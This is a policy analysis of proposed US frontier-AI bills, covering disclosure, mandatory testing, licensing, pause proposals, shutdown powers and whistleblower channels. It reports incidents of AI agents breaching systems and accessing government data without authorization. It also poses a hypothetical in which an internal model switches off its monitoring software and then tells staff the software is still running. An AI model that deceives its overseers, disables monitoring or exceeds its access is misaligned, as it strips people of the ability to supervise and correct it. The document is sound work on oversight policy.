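| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Frontier models | — | Safety plan, incidents | Outside reviewers | Emergency authority over a serious and immediate danger | Sets a minimum that states can exceed | Outline, November 2026 |
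| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models capable of improving themselves | — | — | — | Ban until federal safeguards exist | — | Planned; press accounts |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | AI companies | Before a company operates | Quarterly certifications by executives | Government testing facilities | High-risk systems need approval before release | — | Framework, October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders-Casar) | "Superintelligence" and other advanced AI | During development | — | — | Ban and pause | — | Introduced September 2026 |

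Judging by its title, the AI Incident Reporting Act belongs with the disclosure bills, but its terms and status are unconfirmed.

### Disclosure and audit

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the disclosure bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It carries the main safety provisions of their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

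The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Anyone who starts training a model above the bill's computing threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish information about the model on release. A "large" developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety plan, undergo a yearly outside audit and register with the Commerce Department. Registration is only a filing, and the department wouldn't decide whether the company may train a model.

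A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. A research company with billions in funding but no product could therefore avoid writing a safety plan, even though it might be building the kind of internal model that officials hear least about. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which will be a problem if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

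The bill is stricter than the state laws in two respects. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety plans, which none of the three states does. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and OpenAI might have disputed that the term applied.

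Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan and the company's precautions are good enough. The verifier must consider models that only employees use and report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company chooses the verifier, but the department can revoke the license of one that is too lenient.

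Verifiers would judge whether a company meets "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which means a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, because nobody has a reliable way to compare a benefit like faster drug research with a small chance of mass death.

Under the bill, the verifier could interview employees, and any member of the public, including employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. But the bill does not ban retaliation, so employees would need protection from another law, such as the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

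The bill may change considerably. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach. Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

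The SAFE AI Act that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November has a similar design. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which NIST, the federal standards institute, would lead model testing.

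### How the FRONTIER Act would halt a model

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." Like the state laws, it sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

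A company couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The June export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end before any judge considered the evidence.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose, but it could still try to justify one on other grounds, such as access by a foreign military.

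Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give judges a larger role. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this safeguard after the June order, but the safeguard would also protect its competitors. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so requiring a court order needn't cause much delay if the department has its evidence ready.

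Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill requires the largest developers to respond to a verifier's recommendations within 14 days but sets no penalty for rejecting them. The Commerce Department could partly fill this gap through the rules the bill requires it to write on when corrective action is mandatory.

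An order to stop an AI system accomplishes nothing if the company can't carry it out, so Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a technical means of throttling, suspending or shutting down their systems. The bill would also let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That would limit further damage, but it seems the Secretary could use this power only after a first disaster.

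### Mandatory testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run a testing program for advanced models. The department already oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience with classified technical work. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, possibly including source code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

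The bill requires developers to take part in the program but doesn't require a model to pass. A company could still release a model that did very badly, though Congress would then have an official record of the danger. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight.

Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have discussed a narrower bill about catastrophic risks from AI-enabled nuclear or biological threats. As Klobuchar described the bill, developers would have to check and test their models together with government experts, Hindustan Times reported. The Straits Times reported that no text was public in mid-September. The main unanswered question is what would happen to a model that fails testing.

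The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their research is done by AI without human review. It would also require federal pre-release evaluations to check whether models can do such research alone. But developers could still decline to take part, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, so the bill would not make testing mandatory. One sponsor, Representative George Whitesides, said the bill responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter from AI company employees. His statement is the clearest known link between the letter and a specific bill.

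### Licensing

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would regulate AI companies somewhat like national banks. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

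Her framework goes well beyond safety. A company could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and its board would need labor and public-interest members. Many people who don't object to safety testing would oppose the bill because of these provisions. Requiring Congress to approve each large company also seems unwise, since lobbying and party politics could influence the decision more than test results. The framework doesn't yet define an "AI company."

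Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to an ordinary product license, because it would require approval before a model's release. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agency like the ones that oversee nuclear energy and aviation, but those agencies require approval at different stages. A nuclear regulator must approve a power plant before anyone builds it, which for AI would mean approval before training. An aviation regulator lets a manufacturer build and test a new airliner, but must certify the design before the plane carries passengers. Khanna could choose either approach, but only approval before training would reliably cover a model that its developer never meant to release.

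The case for licensing is that the company has to show its model is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government has to show that the model is dangerous. But regulators need a standard for granting licenses, and researchers don't agree on how to prove that a frontier model is safe. A slow or timid agency could also hold back useful models for years, and large developers could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones.

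### Prohibition or pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. According to Crowell & Moring, the pause would last until Congress or the government has established a safety agency. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, it would last until a federal regulator has established safety rules. The pause could be years longer under the second description, because a new agency may need that long to finish its first rules.

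The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the models behind the Hugging Face breach would already qualify. If a model had to meet every criterion, its developer could argue for a long time that it fell just short.

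Khanna supports that bill but plans his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until a series of federal safeguards is in place, and it would create criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. An engineer could cite such a law when refusing an order to do either. But someone who had already taken part in a violation might be afraid to contact Congress unless the law gave immunity to people who came forward.

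A pause would give regulators time to catch up without requiring them to predict which model will be dangerous. But if it bound only American companies, they could lose ground to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson has raised this objection to emergency regulation.

### State laws and the bills' prospects

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The bill sets no later date for the override, so it would presumably take effect immediately. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system, and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans. In the meantime, developers might not have to report serious incidents to anyone. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wants state laws to stand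 until their replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

States would keep some influence. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for violations. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because protecting employees isn't one of the three subjects.

The FRONTIER Act would permanently override some state laws. The earlier Great American AI Act would have overridden a broader range of them, but only for three years. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said that earlier draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its effect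 on state laws. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers uniform standards to a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

Like the whistleblower bill, any of these bills that doesn't pass by early January will have to start over in the next Congress. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, but it is unclear whether one took place. Disclosure and outside audits probably have the best chance in the next Congress, since both large developers and safety advocates already support them, as Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena. Trump could veto any of these bills, but he has said he favors kill switches, which may help Lieu's proposal.

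### When an internal model fails a safety test

Suppose a very large developer has trained a model for its own programmers and has no plan to release it. On Monday, 1 March 2027, staff test whether the model will deceive them. They give it a programming task and a way to switch off the monitoring software. The model switches the software off and then reports that it is still running. Managers still want programmers to start using the model the following Monday.

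Even if every proposal were already in force, none clearly requires the company to tell the government before that second Monday.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to report the failed test as an incident, because the bill excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible because companies might run fewer such tests if they had to report every bad result. The company would still have to follow its safety plan when deciding whether to use the model, and could face penalties if it didn't. The Commerce Department might learn of the result from the company's next summary of internal risks. If the company had filed its last summary on 28 February, the next could arrive at the end of May, after the model had been at work for nearly three months.

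The company's verifier could alert officials sooner. It would have to report within seven days if it decided its earlier favorable assessment was no longer valid, and within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. But under the bill, the company has to give the verifier information only when asked, so it doesn't have to volunteer each failed test. An employee could tell the verifier what to ask for. The Commerce Secretary could then stop the internal use, but only if one lie in a test was enough to show an imminent catastrophe, which is doubtful.

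Defining an incident differently could produce a much earlier warning. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to promptly report dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. The company might have to report the switched-off monitor under that framework, even though the failure happened in a test.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing mandatory, so the Energy Department could ask for the result or find the same behavior in its own tests. Either could happen before or after 8 March, depending on the department's schedule. The bill's ban applies to releasing a model outside the company, so the company's programmers could start using it while the government was still testing. The Klobuchar-Cruz bill might not cover this failure if it is limited to nuclear and biological threats.

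A license required only for release would not stop the internal use either. Officials might learn of the problem from the quarterly safety certifications that Jayapal's framework would require executives to sign under penalty of perjury, but an executive might decide that one failed test didn't need mentioning. If the company had needed a license before training, officials would have known about the project from the beginning and could have required prompt notice of failed tests as a condition of approval.

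A pause on advanced development might have prevented the company from training the model. If the company had trained the model anyway, it would hardly have volunteered the test result, and officials would probably have depended on an employee to tell them the project existed.

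## Whether present powers are enough

Whether officials need more power over frontier AI depends on how well the current system works and on whom people trust to stop a model. Most of the evidence comes from a single year, and courts have tested only some of the powers officials used that year.

### The main positions

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson fear that binding rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. Johnson mainly objects to moving too fast. The Straits Times reported that he wanted Congress to meet with AI executives and handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies, without stifling innovation. In late September he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

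The administration may still accept some requirements. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat." MeriTalk (2026) reported that he cited Anthropic's visa-form incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, but also said he didn't want to hold developers back.

Supporters of a national statute think oversight shouldn't depend on a company's willingness to cooperate. Carson (2026), who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing. Carson wants mandatory incident reports and guaranteed access for outside auditors, who would work with government examiners.

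On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would also make government testing mandatory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release and generally follow the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review could last 30 days and be extended once by another 30.

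People who favor licensing or a pause think a report may come too late, because the first catastrophic failure might be impossible to recover from. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, WPXI reported.

Others worry less that officials have too little power than that nobody can check how they use it. De Mooy contrasts a process that has published thresholds and deadlines with discretion, which depends on relationships and too often on politics. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, understands why Anthropic in particular fears this. He thinks hostile officials might use broad powers to extract political concessions from the company while ignoring dangerous research. Anthropic also wants a national statute, so it shares both worries.

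### How soon officials would hear of a danger

An Australian case is some of the best evidence for a legal duty to report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. The prime minister called the privacy consequences minor, but his government agreed to consider mandatory reporting.

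A reporting duty shortens only the delay after a company discovers an incident. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's law, Australian officials would probably have heard the news in August, but no earlier, because OpenAI itself didn't know in the weeks before that. Similarly, in the Hugging Face breach, staff noticed odd behavior in May but didn't understand it.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that officials can sometimes learn of incidents without a mandate, but it is fairly weak evidence that the present system works. Hoefer notes that the company itself told the government about the visa applications its model had submitted. Anthropic disclosed them in October, though the model had submitted the first in May. According to Koch, OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Voluntary disclosures also can't show how many incidents companies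 have kept to themselves.

Aviation safety relies on both mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must immediately notify federal investigators of an accident or certain serious incidents. Pilots and other workers can also report mistakes and near-misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days. Regulators therefore hear about dangers that haven't yet caused a crash.

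The comparison with AI is imperfect. A crash leaves wreckage, but the main evidence of an AI agent's escape may be logs on the developer's own servers, so Carson wants a duty to preserve them. The government can also reassure pilots who report problems because it controls their licenses, but AI engineers aren't licensed and mostly fear their employers. A confidential reporting system for AI would therefore need strong protection against retaliation.

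A reporting law can also fail to cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach. But the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

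### Whether a restriction would survive in court

The June export order is the best evidence that officials already have enough power, because Anthropic complied within hours. But the order's legal basis is doubtful, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

De Mooy adds that no statute except the Defense Production Act lets the government make developers hand over their models. Even that Act doesn't clearly let officials test a model. The government's power has therefore depended a good deal on companies' reluctance to fight. A developer with a model that only its American employees use would have less reason to give in.

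A new statute could also leave officials with less power than they have now. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would require a judge's order to halt a model and would bar other agencies from suspending one. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the danger would have to be imminent and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's controls.

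Wiblin describes several more obstacles. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge would give the department's opinion no special weight. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would qualify.

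Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today, but Wiblin believes the White House would keep tools such as export controls. If he is right, the draft would add a weak power to the existing ones. If the ban on other agencies also covers export controls, the draft would replace a fast but legally doubtful power with a slow but more secure one.

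Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected to it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Wiblin wants states to keep the power to halt a model, or at least wants their attorneys general to be able to petition the same court. He considers it dangerous to give control of AI companies to the same people who control the military and intelligence agencies. His proposal would also let states act if a Commerce Secretary ignored a real danger, though developers would have more officials to defend themselves against.

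Banking law shows that regulators can act quickly and still face a judge soon afterwards. Federal regulators can issue a temporary order against a bank when its conduct is likely to make it insolvent, and the bank has 10 days to ask a federal court to set the order aside. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer generally couldn't challenge a provisional order until a final one followed. Congress could easily copy the banking procedure, but AI regulators would lack similar evidence for their orders. Bank regulators can calculate how much capital a bank has left, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

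De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons and a right of appeal, which she calls the minimum in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export controls. Officials don't seem to have met that minimum when they used export controls in June, since Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the danger. But her point is sound, because a company can't fix a problem that officials won't describe.

### Whether the government has the expertise and staff

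Gottheimer argues that private testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But the government has shortages too. CAISI's budget, for example, is only $10 million a year. The NSA is much larger, but its expertise is in intelligence and hacking, and Gottheimer's bill would also have it review models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline, so a shortage of reviewers could allow models to be released before their mandatory reviews were finished.

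The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of nearly $1 billion a year, most of it from fees on the companies it regulates, and stations full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Congress could charge frontier developers similar fees, which they could afford. But an inspector's knowledge of a reactor stays useful for decades because the reactor changes little, while a new AI model can be out of date within months. An agency would also have to compete with the salaries developers pay to hire people who understand the models.

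Even a well-funded regulator can miss a danger. The FAA had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the plane's new flight-control software, a delay he considered catastrophic. A House committee later found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the delay. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

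When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its weaknesses quickly. They had access, legal power and much of the relevant information, but used their power too slowly.

Both failures suggest that a license for AI would protect the public only if the agency had independent experts who were willing to refuse it. The 737 MAX is also a warning against relying too heavily on a developer's own tests. Neither failure shows that these industries would be safer without regulators.

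Finance also offers a way to pay for expertise without a large new agency. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies form a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards. FINRA, a private organization funded by the securities industry, already plays this role for stockbrokers and can pay industry salaries. But federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. In an AI version, direct rivals would judge one another, or might agree to be lenient.

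### Whether staff trust their reporting channels

There is little evidence on trust. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. A large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. One person who answered AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from reporting, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure.

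AIWI doesn't give a sample size for the interviews or the survey, and people who talk to a whistleblower group are probably more worried than their colleagues. The group did qualify its criticism in *Call on AI Companies*, writing that conversations with insiders had left it with an "okay" impression of at least one company's system.

AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It takes 5 to 15 minutes and includes questions only an insider should be able to answer, to filter out impostors. AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which may put off cautious employees. It is unclear whether AIWI has published any results.

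In a Movchan Agency survey with much more dramatic results, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

The sample size and method are unconfirmed. The question covered concerns about a system's abilities or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who didn't mention that a chatbot made arithmetic mistakes would count among the 82 percent. "AI workers" may include many people who have never worked for a frontier developer. The survey is a reason to study the problem properly, but the 82 percent figure shouldn't guide policy on its own.

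Some employees do speak up. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, workers urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, six people told reporters for The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The reporters interviewed a dozen employees at several companies. But supporting a general pause alongside many colleagues may be easier than reporting a specific problem in one's own team.

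Company documents give some reasons to distrust internal reporting channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 25 percent for its speak-up culture, because the framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but doesn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. The score rates only the written framework, and staff may trust the system more or less than that score suggests.

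### Useful warnings or leaked secrets

AIWI also reviewed six publicly named whistleblowers in technology and AI. It reports that all six tried internal channels before going outside, and that the company changed something in every case. These cases became well known, so they are little evidence of what happens to warnings that had no effect. AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report, in which three-quarters of the people who received rewards had first raised the problem inside their company. This is better evidence that employees don't usually go straight to the government, though it covers only those whose tips succeeded.

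Rewards can still weaken internal reporting. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes a Justice Department program that gives credit only for information the department doesn't already have. Employees therefore have a reason to report to the department before telling their employer. The SEC reduces this problem by treating an employee's internal report as the filing date if the employee also reports to the SEC within 120 days. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards, so the objection hardly applies to it.

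A more practical concern is the number of poor tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI office would need enough technical staff to find an engineer's memo about a sandbox among hundreds of predictions of catastrophe. Tips are also easier for the SEC to assess, because it can check many of them against accounts and trading records. An AI office may have to judge a warning about a future test before any harm has occurred.

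No AI employee's confidential report to Congress or an agency is known to have exposed a developer's secrets, but few such reports are public, so this is only mildly reassuring. Weak protection for employees who report concerns doesn't keep information inside a company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found plenty of sources willing to talk. A company worried about secrets should generally prefer that employees instead report confidentially to an official who can verify their claims.

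*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that extending the protection to contractors and other outsiders could improve accountability, but developers might have to build more reporting channels. Each new channel gives more people access to sensitive details.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends handling technical disagreements through something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, in which a panel considers an employee's objection and the employee can appeal. The paper acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation. The commission's process also serves a regulator's own staff. At a private developer, an appeal would offer little protection if the executive who wanted to launch the model had the final decision, so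 an outside body would need to hear it.

### Whether rules would slow American developers

The warning about China applies much more to some proposals than others. Filing an incident report takes staff time but doesn't stop a training run, and a single federal reporting system could be less work than several state ones.

A review before release would set American developers back more, but by a limited amount. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of China's. If every American model waits 30 days for a review, the lead in released models falls to about five months. It should then stay there, because developers can work on the next model during the review. A pause on development, however, could shorten the lead by a month for each month it lasts.

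Present powers can slow developers too. The June export order cut off customers' access to Anthropic's models without warning, and De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now know they could lose a critical supplier this way. Published rules might delay developers more on an average model but less in a crisis.

Existing law may hinder a slowdown that companies want. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic feared that an agreement among themselves could raise antitrust concerns, The Irish Times reported. Congress could remove that obstacle by authorizing such an agreement or by setting the same limits for every developer, though it couldn't make Chinese companies join.

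Opponents of regulation can point to nuclear power. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the estimated cost. Construction problems caused much of the delay, so regulation's contribution is hard to determine. Still, the industry shows that a country can keep a strict licensing system while building very little.

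Aviation is a better example for supporters, because American manufacturers remained among the world's largest under mandatory certification. But a foreign airliner needs American approval before an American airline can fly it, so foreign rivals face similar rules. Some Chinese AI models, however, can be downloaded and run without American approval. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar such models from federal devices, but it wouldn't stop a company in Brazil from choosing one over an American model still under review.
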